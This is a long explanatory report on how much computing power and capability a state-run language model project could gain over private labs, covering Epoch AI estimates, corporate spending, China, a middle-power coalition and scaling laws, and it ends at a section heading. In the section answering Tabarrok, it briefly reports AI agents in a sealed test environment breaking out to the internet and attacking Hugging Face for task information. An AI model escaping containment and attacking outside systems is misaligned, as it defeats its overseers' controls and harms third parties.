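# What a state-run language model project could achieve compared with private labs

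## What a state-run language model project is

In a state-run language model project, a government owns or directs the training of a large language model, using its own staff or contractors. A large language model is a computer program that has learned from vast amounts of text to write, answer questions, produce code and carry out tasks on a computer. Private labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the strongest models with private money. Governments have also trained models, often for particular languages or kinds of user, but none has publicly put the resources of a great power behind one. A government that did might get a bigger model. It might also keep the model's abilities, or even its existence, secret, which a company has little reason to do.

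### How a language model is made

Developers begin with pretraining. They take a huge body of text, much of it from the internet, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A training program gives the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine these probabilities, so that the token that actually came next becomes a little more probable. The model acquires grammar and arithmetic without anyone programming them in, because they improve its predictions.

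Most of the cost is computation. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six operations per weight per token. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion weights and was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, so it needed about 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern gives an equivalent figure of 3,640 petaflop/s-days and a cost of around $5 million.

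A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers add post-training. They show the model examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a person, another model or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. This stage matters more than it used to. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts. Its summary, reprinted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), attributes a growing share of recent gains to techniques that developers apply after pretraining, including letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer.

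Running the finished model is called inference. It doesn't change the weights, but it occupies chips for as long as anyone uses the model, and a developer with more chips can run more copies or give each copy more time on a problem. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone who has the file and suitable chips can run the model. GPT-3's weights took up 500 to 800 gigabytes, which Gwern estimated would fit on at most $30 worth of hard drive, although the model had cost millions of dollars. Some developers publish their weights, and a government can download one of these open-weight models and adapt it to its own purposes. Developers who keep their weights private have to protect the file from being copied.

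### Four forms of state involvement

In the simplest kind of state-run project, a public laboratory trains the model. Argonne National Laboratory in the United States is doing this with AuroraGPT, a research assistant that *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) lists among publicly owned models.

A government can also set the goal and pay contractors to do the work. India's national programme, IndiaAI, got access to more than 18,000 AI chips from ten companies, which still own the machines and rent them out at a discount for the first 36 months. Because the lowest bidders get the first orders, critics fear that the government will get old chips. The programme also supports public language models for Indian languages that companies would be unlikely to serve.

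Consolidation goes much further, with the state bringing the private labs and their chips together under its direction. No government has done this, so the example is a forecast. In the chapter *IV. The Project* of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the leading American labs would merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with the big cloud companies and the government. He expected a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather than literal nationalisation.

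Finally, a government can buy or adapt private models, but a customer has little control over what the supplier will build or license. An essay in War on the Rocks recounts that Anthropic lost its contract with the US Department of Defense after it refused to give way on uses connected with lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. The department could drop Anthropic, but it could not make the company provide what it wanted. It then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", an action the courts found unlawful.

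Public laboratories, contractor projects and consolidation all count as state-run, because in each the government decides what to train. Buying a model does not count, even if an agency fine-tunes it on its own files, because a company has already made the choices that determine most of what the model can do.

Sitaraman and Parek of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, study "public AI", by which they mean government efforts at any level of the industry: chips, cloud computing, models or applications. This category is much wider than state-run language model projects. It includes Britain's £500 million of university supercomputers, even if the government never commissions a model. Sitaraman and Parek identify four approaches. Under "outsourced provision" governments contract with firms, and under "networked collaboration" they fund universities and non-profits. "State-corporate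 fusion" works through investment funds and state-owned enterprises. "Public options" are resources that a government pays for and runs itself.

AuroraGPT is a public option and clearly meets the definition of a state-run project. Outsourced provision meets it only in part, since the category includes IndiaAI but also the National AI Research Resource, an American pilot scheme in which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic donate model access for researchers. Chinese labs are harder to classify. The Chinese government supplies venture capital to AI start-ups, holds stakes in some of them and has social ties to their leaders. A Chinese lab with a state shareholder still counts as private unless officials decide what it trains, because influencing a company is different from directing a training run. Outsiders will not always be able to tell whether officials do this. In the United Arab Emirates,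 where members of the royal families both invest in AI projects and head government agencies, Sitaraman and Parek found the extent of state involvement often unclear.

### Where the question comes from

People were calling for a government crash programme in AI before language models seemed impressive. Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* described such calls as "thick on the ground" when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had just announced $2 billion for AI over five years. A former head of DARPA's cognitive systems work said then that a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, would likely be necessary.

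GPT-3 made it possible to estimate the cost of such a project. Gwern argued in 2020 that performance had kept improving predictably as models grew, with no sign of levelling off, and that the sums involved were trivial. GPT-3 was expensive for a machine learning experiment but "cheap by scientific/commercial/military/government budget standards". He proposed a mocking unit, the milli-Manhattan-Project, and estimated that a model a hundred times larger than GPT-3 would cost up to ten of them, or one hundredth of the bomb programme. He doubted that many organisations would act on this, let alone start an arms race. He was wrong about that, though companies increased their spending before governments did.

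Aschenbrenner's forecast turned a remark about budgets into a prediction with dates. Some form of government project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people at all mental work) would exist by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. His reasoning runs as follows:

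- AI much smarter than people would be decisive in war, so that a lead of a few months could settle a conflict.
- A start-up cannot keep its weights and methods from Chinese intelligence. Protection at that level means vetting, constant monitoring and guarded data centres, and only a state can supply those.
- Governments will not leave a weapon of that power under the command of a chief executive.
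- Competing companies will find it hard to slow down for safety, whereas a single project could spend some of its lead on caution.

He expected the state to be slow and clumsy at first. He compared this to the spring of 2020, when American officials dismissed Covid for weeks and Congress then appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. He also insisted that *The Project* described what would happen, whether or not anyone liked it.

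The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok replied a month later, accepting nearly all of this but rejecting the conclusion. He argued that even if AI becomes enormously powerful and essential to armies, so were electricity, steel, explosives and computing, and governments remained customers for all of them, often not even the largest. A B-2 bomber depends on electricity and jet engines, but its secrets are in particular blueprints and the knowledge of particular engineers, so the state can restrict the last few steps of production and leave the rest of the industry open. On this view, nuclear weapons are the exception among military technologies. Which pattern AI follows depends on whether a trained model is more like a bomb or more like electricity, which does nothing until someone wires it into a machine. As evidence for the second, Tabarrok cited a software engineering test on which GPT-4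 alone solved about 2% of the problems, while a product that added tools and procedures around a model solved 14 to 23%.

That evidence no longer holds up well. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents in a sealed environment when, according to War on the Rocks, they found a weakness, reached the internet and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get information that would help with their task. Nobody had connected them to a weapon. Model weights also differ from electricity in a way that matters a lot to a security service, because a thief who copies the weights gets most of what the training run paid for. So the bomb comparison looks stronger than it did in 2024. But Tabarrok claimed only that a state project is not inevitable, and that is still true, because a government can respond to dangerous models with export controls, security rules or contracts without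 training its own.

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created, formally proposed that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the first key recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners voted for. They proposed a contractor project, with multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies and a "DX rating", the highest priority grade in the defence supply system, which obliges suppliers to fill rated orders ahead of others.

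President Trump, who prefers to call AI "super intelligence", announced the US Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The Force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, coordinates federal policy and does not train models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that at its first official meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted its charter and commissioned a report on AI risk, but discussed no new laws or rules. Its later work has been similar. On 3 December, officials met six companies to set dates for external audits and internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

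The Force could still matter to the question because Clayton has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to recommend what role the federal government should play, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. Government control can also tighten without a state-run project. In *Locked Down*, Leicht points to limits on who may use frontier models (those at or near the best general capability in existence) and to the shift of AI policy from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies. He expects the trend to continue because the security risks are real.

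### The trouble with the Manhattan Project analogy

The White House has compared its Genesis Mission, a federal AI programme, to the Manhattan Project. The historian Adam Tooze criticises this comparison in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"). He objects that the leading figures in AI are businessmen with large conflicts of interest, whereas scientists, soldiers and civil servants led the Manhattan Project. Poneman (2024) argues in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that the people, intellectual property and investment are all in the private sector already. In the 1940s the American government started the atomic programme and oversaw it throughout. A state-run AI project would begin by catching up with companies, hiring from them or taking them over.

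The objection in War on the Rocks is about control. Nuclear-armed states guard their weapons and build systems to prevent unauthorised use, while AI companies make money by spreading their products as widely and quickly as they can. An American president, who can order a nuclear launch, is elected and can be impeached, whereas the executives who decide to release a model answer to investors. This seems right about private labs, but it applies less to a state-run project, which needs no customers and could keep its model in a guarded building. Such a project could not recall similar models that private labs had already sold or published, so the value of its secrecy would depend on how far its model was ahead of theirs.

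Comparing scale means setting the money, chips and electricity a government could bring together against those of the largest private lab, then asking how much more capable a model the difference would produce. On secrecy, private labs are themselves only partly open. They test unreleased models internally and guard their weights, but they also sell access, seek investors and recruit in public. A government could classify its methods, its weights, its uses of a model, or the whole project. Hiding the whole project would be harder than protecting a file of weights, because it would mean concealing data centres, power supplies and many people, and it would get harder as the project grew.

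## How much computing power a government could assemble

In July 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chips, money and data behind AI, published the most detailed public estimate of the computing power an American project could assemble. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) imagine a project that the US government starts, that pools private companies' chips, and that takes the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme did at its peak. Assuming ample money and political support, and considering only what is physically possible, they estimate that the project could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That is 500 times the largest run they knew of, xAI's Grok 3, and almost 10,000 times GPT-4's.

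The arithmetic mostly holds up. The electricity figure does not, and private companies have since overtaken the spending that made the project sound extraordinary.

### From dollars to a training run

The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP in its most expensive year, which would be about $122 billion in 2025. NASA took 0.8% at the height of Apollo, or about $244 billion. Berg and Ho use the Apollo figure and suppose that the government spends it every year for three years. They then convert the money into computation:

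- A fifth of the money goes on things other than hardware, so they multiply by 0.8.
- Chips give 30% more computation per dollar each year. Three years of spending therefore buy as much as 1 + 1.3 + 1.69, or 3.99, years at 2025 prices. The total is equivalent to $779 billion of 2025 hardware.
- An H100, the Nvidia chip that serves as the industry's yardstick, gives 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second per dollar. $779 billion buys 1.7 × 10²² operations per second.
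- A 100-day run lasts 8.64 million seconds, which brings the theoretical maximum to 1.5 × 10²⁹ operations.
- Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so they reach only about 40% of their maximum. Berg and Ho also assume 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which doubles the speed.

The result is 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which matches the paper's estimate. The paper describes this as about 10,000 times GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵, but it is closer to 5,700 times. A budget the size of the Manhattan Project's would give half as much. The December 2027 date is slightly optimistic. A 100-day training run would have to start in September 2027 to finish by then, but three years of spending from July 2025 would not end until mid-2028.

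Their second method estimates how many chips will be in the country, regardless of the budget. They take Nvidia's sales, estimate the American share, depreciate the hardware over four years and extend the trend. This gives 27 million H100-equivalents, a unit that counts different kinds of chips by their maximum speed. Berg and Ho say that these chips could perform 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Under the first method's assumptions, though, they would perform about 1.8 × 10²⁹. To reach 3 × 10²⁹, they would have to run at 65% of their maximum speed instead of 40%. The headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ still holds because it is close to the corrected number.

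A more important assumption in both methods is that every chip in the project works on a single training run for 100 days, which is more than a quarter of the whole fleet's capacity for a year. Private labs instead spend most of their research computing on experiments. Berg and Ho also mention that large runs need smaller trial runs first, which take time however many chips are available. They suggest that this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. So 2 × 10²⁹ is best read as an upper limit on what the hardware could do.

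### The electricity would be a bigger problem

Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), somewhat more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7 GW, and conclude that power would not hold the project back. Their footnote gives the inputs. A server with eight H100s draws 10,200 watts, or 1,275 per chip, and cooling and other overheads add 10%. At that rate, 27 million chips would need 38 GW. Newer chips use less energy for the same work, which roughly halves the total. Berg and Ho also multiply by 0.4, the utilisation figure, to reach 7.4 GW.

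This last step looks like a mistake. A chip that does 40% of its maximum arithmetic draws more than 40% of its maximum power, because it also uses electricity to move data between memory and processor and to exchange results with other chips. Without the 0.4, the project needs about 18.5 GW.

OpenAI's data centres provide a check on Berg and Ho's total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.9 GW and roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. Berg and Ho's total implies 0.27 kilowatts each. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, as they assume, new chips would still need about 0.56 kilowatts per H100-equivalent after two more years, about twice their figure. The corrected total implies 0.69 kilowatts, which is plausible for a mix of older and newer chips.

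The plan for a single site looks doubtful at the corrected figure of 18.5 GW. Berg and Ho pointed out that American companies had already planned 8.8 GW of new gas-fired generation for 2027, which is comfortably more than the original 7.4 GW but less than half of 18.5 GW. They also considered expanding data centres under construction at Abilene in Texas and Homer City in Pennsylvania by taking power from nearby plants. They estimated that this would need around 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's. With 18.5 GW at one site, the shares rise to about 10% and 29%. The best precedent they found for building so much generation in a small area was around 10 GW.

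The full 8.8 GW from the new gas plants could still run about 13 million H100-equivalents, enough for roughly 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. This is half the headline figure and more than 200 times the compute used to train Grok 3. Berg and Ho put the cost of the smaller power supply at about $8 billion, so even the larger one might cost $20 billion, which is small next to the project's $244 billion a year. Construction time is a bigger obstacle than cost. Epoch found in earlier work that plants above 3 GW take around five years to build, though a government that could put its own orders first might shorten this.

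Berg and Ho treat a single site as the worst case. Chips already installed around the country have power, so a government that took over existing data centres would need few new power plants. It would then have to train one model across many sites, which Berg and Ho don't examine.

### Private companies now spend three Apollos a year

Four private companies now invest far more than $244 billion a year, which in 2025 seemed like a sum only a state would spend. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026 alone, 84% more than a year earlier. They planned to spend between $720 and $740 billion in the whole of 2026, three times Apollo's peak annual spending and six times the Manhattan Project's. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives the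 same annual figures as Fitzgerald for the two companies whose plans it reports, about $220 billion for Amazon and $170 billion for Microsoft.

The comparison also holds as a share of the economy. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) adds Oracle to the four companies and finds that their capital spending was 2.3% of American GDP in the first nine months of 2026, up from 1.33% in 2025. Apollo's spending peaked at 0.8%. In November 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for a single quarter, which as a share of GDP is nearly as much as the Manhattan Project spent in a full year at its height.

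Only part of this spending is on AI in the United States. Amazon's cloud division accounted for about 65% of the company's capital spending in the third quarter, and the five companies also build abroad. Even if a third of the four companies' total went to warehouses, foreign sites and other business, the rest would be twice Apollo's spending.

One company may soon spend more than the Apollo programme cost. SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI, plans to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centres in Tennessee, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* ("Tech giants lost $900 billion in market value because of AI"), which summarises Financial Times reporting.

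An Apollo-sized annual budget would still be five or six times what either OpenAI or Anthropic spends on computing. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, triple its 2025 budget, Epoch AI reports. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The gap in computing power would be smaller than the gap in spending, because the labs mostly rent their machines. A year's rent covers only part of what the machines cost, while a government that bought them would pay the full price at the start.

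The labs' future commitments are larger still. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute, according to its stock market filing (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). Tom's Hardware added up every deal named in the filing, including some estimates and upper limits, and got roughly $800 billion over a period running to 2036 (*Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). By comparison, three years of Apollo spending would come to $732 billion.

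### Money cannot buy chips that nobody has made

Private spending has also produced the chips that Berg and Ho expected, and well ahead of their date. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The total had tripled in a year, so about 13 million of them were new. Since 2024 the amount of new capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year, report Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, who also find that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If those rates held through 2026, the world total would pass 50 million by December and the American share would be around 38 million. Berg and Ho's 27 million were meant for the end of 2027. (They counted only Nvidia's chips, which explains part of the difference. They estimated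 that Google's own chips made up about a quarter of AI capacity in mid-2024.)

The United States probably already has enough chips for the training run described above, even without a national project, but the chips belong to many owners and are in use for other work.

A government that wanted computing power beyond these would face the same limits as everyone else. Epoch AI estimated how long each kind of expansion takes and concluded that every tenfold increase in a lab's computing power adds about a year of waiting.

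| What the developer has to do | Size of investment | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

An Apollo-sized budget would reach the last row of this table within two years. Until new chip factories opened, the government would spend much of that money outbidding companies for chips that existing factories were going to make anyway. It would get a larger share of the supply at a higher price, while the total supply grew slowly. It could get the same share for less money by placing priority orders, which the Defense Production Act allows.

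These times are averages, and some builders have been much faster. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one or two years is normal. Epoch AI also expected growth in computing power to slow soon because investors would refuse to fund huge expansions all at once. OpenAI's plan to triple its spending in 2026 doesn't look like a slowdown. But one may still come, because the companies are running out of their own money. Fitzgerald found that free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was negative in the third quarter at Amazon, Google and Meta.

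A budget on the scale of the Apollo programme could make the most difference if investors lost confidence and AI companies cut back. A government doesn't need to earn a return on its chips, so it could keep buying, and it would find chips and half-built data centres for sale. While private spending keeps growing towards the trillion dollars that Fitzgerald expects for 2027, public money alone buys much less of an advantage.

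### Consolidation

A state could put everyone's chips under single control, which a company could not easily do. Berg and Ho estimate in a footnote that this would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, even if no new power plants were built. They think it would bring forward the growth of training runs by about a year.

Epoch's later figures make it possible to check this. These are its median estimates of the computing power that the five largest American developers used at the end of 2025:

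| Developer | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 |

Together they had about 6.1 million, 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. The ranges are wide, especially for Google DeepMind, which could have had between 1 million and 2.5 million. Its range is so wide because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips between the lab and its other businesses.

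A government could go further and take chips that no frontier lab was using. The five labs probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power. The rest goes to video recommendations, advertising, cloud customers and smaller companies' models. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, allowing three months for buyers to install what they had bought. If 72% of them were in the United States, a project that took all the American chips would have had about 11.5 million, or 6.6 times OpenAI's share. Berg and Ho's factor of four to five is therefore more than merging the labs would provide and less than taking every American chip would. Exceeding that factor would mean shutting down services that hundreds of millions of people use.

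A government that took over OpenAI and Anthropic would mostly acquire leases on computing hardware, because the labs own very little of what they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others. Aschenbrenner was therefore right to include the cloud companies in his imagined joint venture. The labs also use several makes of chip, and Anthropic alone uses Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's. Totals in H100-equivalents treat these chips as interchangeable, which is more or less true when each group runs its own experiments or its own copies of a finished model. A single training run across all of them would be much harder and would waste some of the theoretical total.

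The gain from consolidation is also shrinking, because the biggest labs are growing faster than the industry. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. In an illustration by Epoch AI, if the top two labs have a fifth of the world's computing power and keep growing a third faster than everyone else, they will have two fifths in two and a half years and about four fifths within five. By then, if the two labs were equal in size, a government that merged them and seized every other chip in the world would have only two and a half times as much computing power as either had before.

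### Chips that serve no customers

A private lab has to divide its chips between research and paying customers. A state-run project could use nearly all of its chips for research. How much it would gain from this depends on what share of their chips the labs already use for research.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for research and training and the other half to serve users. Based on press reports, Epoch AI also estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing that year and $2.7 billion on serving customers, a split of 60 to 40. The latest figures, from Anthropic's stock market filing, lean further towards research. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, at most 27% of this went on serving paying customers, up to another 7% on free access, and at least 66% on training, research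 and the company's own use of its models.

A lab that stopped serving customers would double its research computing power if it had OpenAI's split between research and customer use, and increase it by about half if it had Anthropic's. Anthropic's figure seems the better guide to the present because it is newer and comes from a company's accounts, although the two labs have different businesses and OpenAI serves around a billion people. Anthropic also told investors that its customers want more computing power than it can supply, so it is already turning some of them away while using most of its chips for research.

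If all five labs had divided their computing between research and serving the public as OpenAI did in 2025, a project that merged them and stopped serving the public would have had about seven times the research computing of the largest lab. With Anthropic's 2026 split, it would have a little over five times as much.

A government project would still need chips to run its models. Anthropic's research figure includes running models for its own staff, and AI agents already write much of the code at the leading labs. A state-run project would want as many of these agents as it could get. If intelligence agencies and the armed forces also used the model, they would take up chips as paying customers do.

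The research budget contains a much larger reserve of computing power. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $500 million out of $5 billion, or 9.6%, on the runs that produced released models in 2024. The rest paid for experiments, for generating training data and for models that the company never released. Final runs also took a minority of the spending at two much smaller Chinese companies that had published their accounts, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

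A government could in principle reverse these proportions and put most of its chips into one run, as Berg and Ho's calculation in effect assumes. This would be risky, because labs use experiments to find out which methods will work at a larger scale, and a mistake in a 100-day run on the nation's entire stock of chips would be very expensive. In their footnote on consolidation, Berg and Ho make the safer assumption that the largest run keeps the same share of total computing power as before.

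A merged project would need fewer experiments, because five rival labs presumably test many of the same ideas in secret from one another, and the project would need to test each idea only once. Denain and Wu raise the possibility that a developer behind the frontier can also skip experiments by learning from those ahead. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and they consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion. If the idea is right, a government that started from nothing instead of taking over the leading labs might need less experimental computing than a frontier lab, but only while it was behind.

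### What governments have now

No government owns enough chips to begin such a project. Even if all 18,000 or so chips in India's programme were as fast as an H100, they would provide 1% of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The American intelligence agencies have some of the largest technology budgets of any public body, yet in 2026 they ran short of chips just trying to use models that companies had already trained.

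According to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on classified material because they lacked suitable data centres. Classified networks never connect to the public internet, so they need data centres of their own. The new versions required Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which need liquid cooling and far more electricity than the older classified data centres could provide. The agencies hadn't set aside enough money in earlier years to build new ones. The NSA kept using Anthropic's Mythos, which also runs on older chips, but it needed the White House chief of staff's permission because of the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label.

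In May 2026 the White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy chips and the infrastructure for them. Congress still had to agree, and in the meantime the administration moved $800 million from other purposes. At Berg and Ho's prices, adjusted for a year's improvement, $9 billion would buy around 200,000 H100-equivalents, about an eighth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The $9 billion is almost exactly what Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026, and less than it spent in the following three months.

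The delay may matter more than the sum. Even with the money, the agencies would have waited a long time for Amazon and other contractors to build suitable data centres, because companies can't quickly convert commercial ones to classified work. Amazon had announced a $50 billion programme to upgrade its government cloud the year before. A government that consolidated private chips would face the same obstacle. It could have the industry's computing power soon, but moving it onto a classified network would take years of construction.

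### China

A Chinese project would gain more from pooling computing power, because it would start with much less. About 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. That share of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 is about 2 million for the whole country. If the Chinese government had controlled all of them, it would have had slightly more computing power than OpenAI alone.

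This figure is rough. It excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, and it may miss some chips made in China because Epoch's country totals come from a study of chip imports. But it would have to be wrong by a factor of three for a unified China to match the five American labs combined.

Individual sites show the same gap. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China, and Epoch estimated in November 2026 that it has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2. China has plenty of electricity, which would be the main constraint on a single American site, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. A government can order companies to share their chips, but this doesn't increase the total number available.

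Two million chips could still train a formidable model. Under Berg and Ho's assumptions, they could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, more than 30 times the compute used to train Grok 3, though older or less efficient chips would lower this figure. Consolidation could therefore plausibly give China a project on the scale of a leading American lab, as long as the United States did not consolidate as well. If both countries consolidated and kept their current shares of the world's chips, the American project would be about seven times larger.

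### A coalition of middle powers

No other country could assemble nearly as much computing power on its own. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) works out what it would take for the European Union, Canada and Australia to build a frontier model together, with Britain, Japan and South Korea welcome to join. Leicht wrote it days after the American government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5, cutting off users in allied countries too.

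He puts the cost at $500 billion over four years, with spending each year close to the Manhattan Project's peak rate. Chips and data centres would cost $275–300 billion. About $65 billion would go to staff, including compensation for the shares that researchers would give up by leaving American labs. Another $80 billion would go to maintaining support among voters and industries, through cheaper electricity and payments to regions that host data centres. The rest would cover buying existing AI companies, renting chips until the new data centres open, energy, and access to foreign AI agents.

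For this, the coalition would get at least 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, drawing 5–6 GW. A Blackwell chip has somewhat more computing power than two H100s, so the total is around 7 million H100-equivalents, or four times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Leicht compares it to the expansion that one major American lab has already scheduled. He says he is no expert on chips and trusts only the order of magnitude.

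Even that comparison may overstate the coalition's position. Epoch AI reports that some forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5–6 GW each by the end of 2026. OpenAI's own forecast for 2027 was in the low double digits. The coalition would reach the level forecast for 2026 only around 2030. It would have few customers at first, so it could use more of its chips for research, and Leicht counts on this. If it devoted all 6 GW to research, it would match the research computing power of a company with 12 GW that, like OpenAI, split its capacity evenly between research and other uses. OpenAI expected to have about 12 GW at the end of 2027.

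Leicht proposes to cover the early years by taking government supercomputers from the scientists who now use them and renting whatever other computing power is available. He budgets $25 billion for this. Anthropic was paying xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent one group of chips, and at that price the money would last 20 months.

The coalition would also depend on the United States for almost every chip, and Washington could stop the sales with the kind of export controls it used on Fable 5. Leicht proposes threatening retaliation, since European and Asian companies make the lithography machines, materials and memory that Nvidia's suppliers need. He calls this a highly risky bet, because it would use up the coalition's best bargaining power on getting permission to buy chips. He doubts that the governments will attempt any of it.

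## How much capability extra computing power buys

A government that pooled the leading American labs' chips could have several times the computing power of the largest lab. At the pace of recent years, a fivefold advantage would put it roughly seven months ahead. This estimate combines separate measurements of how a model's errors shrink as compute grows and how fast the whole field improves, and both measurements have weaknesses. The field also seems to have sped up a lot during 2026, so the same compute advantage would give a shorter lead.

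### What the scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. Developers average this over text the model has never seen. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 13.5%. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, or about 7.4 in this case, so the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

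The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), then tested their conclusions on a larger one called Chinchilla. Their formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. They fitted E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that even an infinitely large model with infinite text would have, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The second term is the penalty for a limited model and the third is the penalty for limited text. These two make up the reducible loss, which is the part that more compute can remove.

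For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00. This is only an illustration, since OpenAI used different text from the text used to fit the formula. Most of the reducible loss comes from the third term, so GPT-3 was too big for the amount of text it was trained on.

Training compute, C, is about 6ND, so a developer with more of it has to divide the increase between weights, N, and text, D. The best division makes N grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Both penalties then shrink at the same rate, and the reducible loss falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), or C^−0.154. Five times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 0.78, which would lower the total loss in the GPT-3 example from 2.00 to 1.93.

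Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce this fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They recovered the data points from a chart in the original paper and found that the published values did not match them well. Their own values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, which make extra compute slightly more useful:

| Increase in compute | Fall in reducible loss, original fit | Fall in reducible loss, re-estimate |
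|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10% | 12% |
| 5 times | 22% | 25% |
| 10 times | 30% | 34% |
| 100 times | 51% | 56% |

Returns diminish quickly on either fit. If a developer uses five times the compute to cut its reducible loss by 22%, it needs 25 times the original compute to cut the remaining reducible loss by another 22%.

### Lower loss and useful skill

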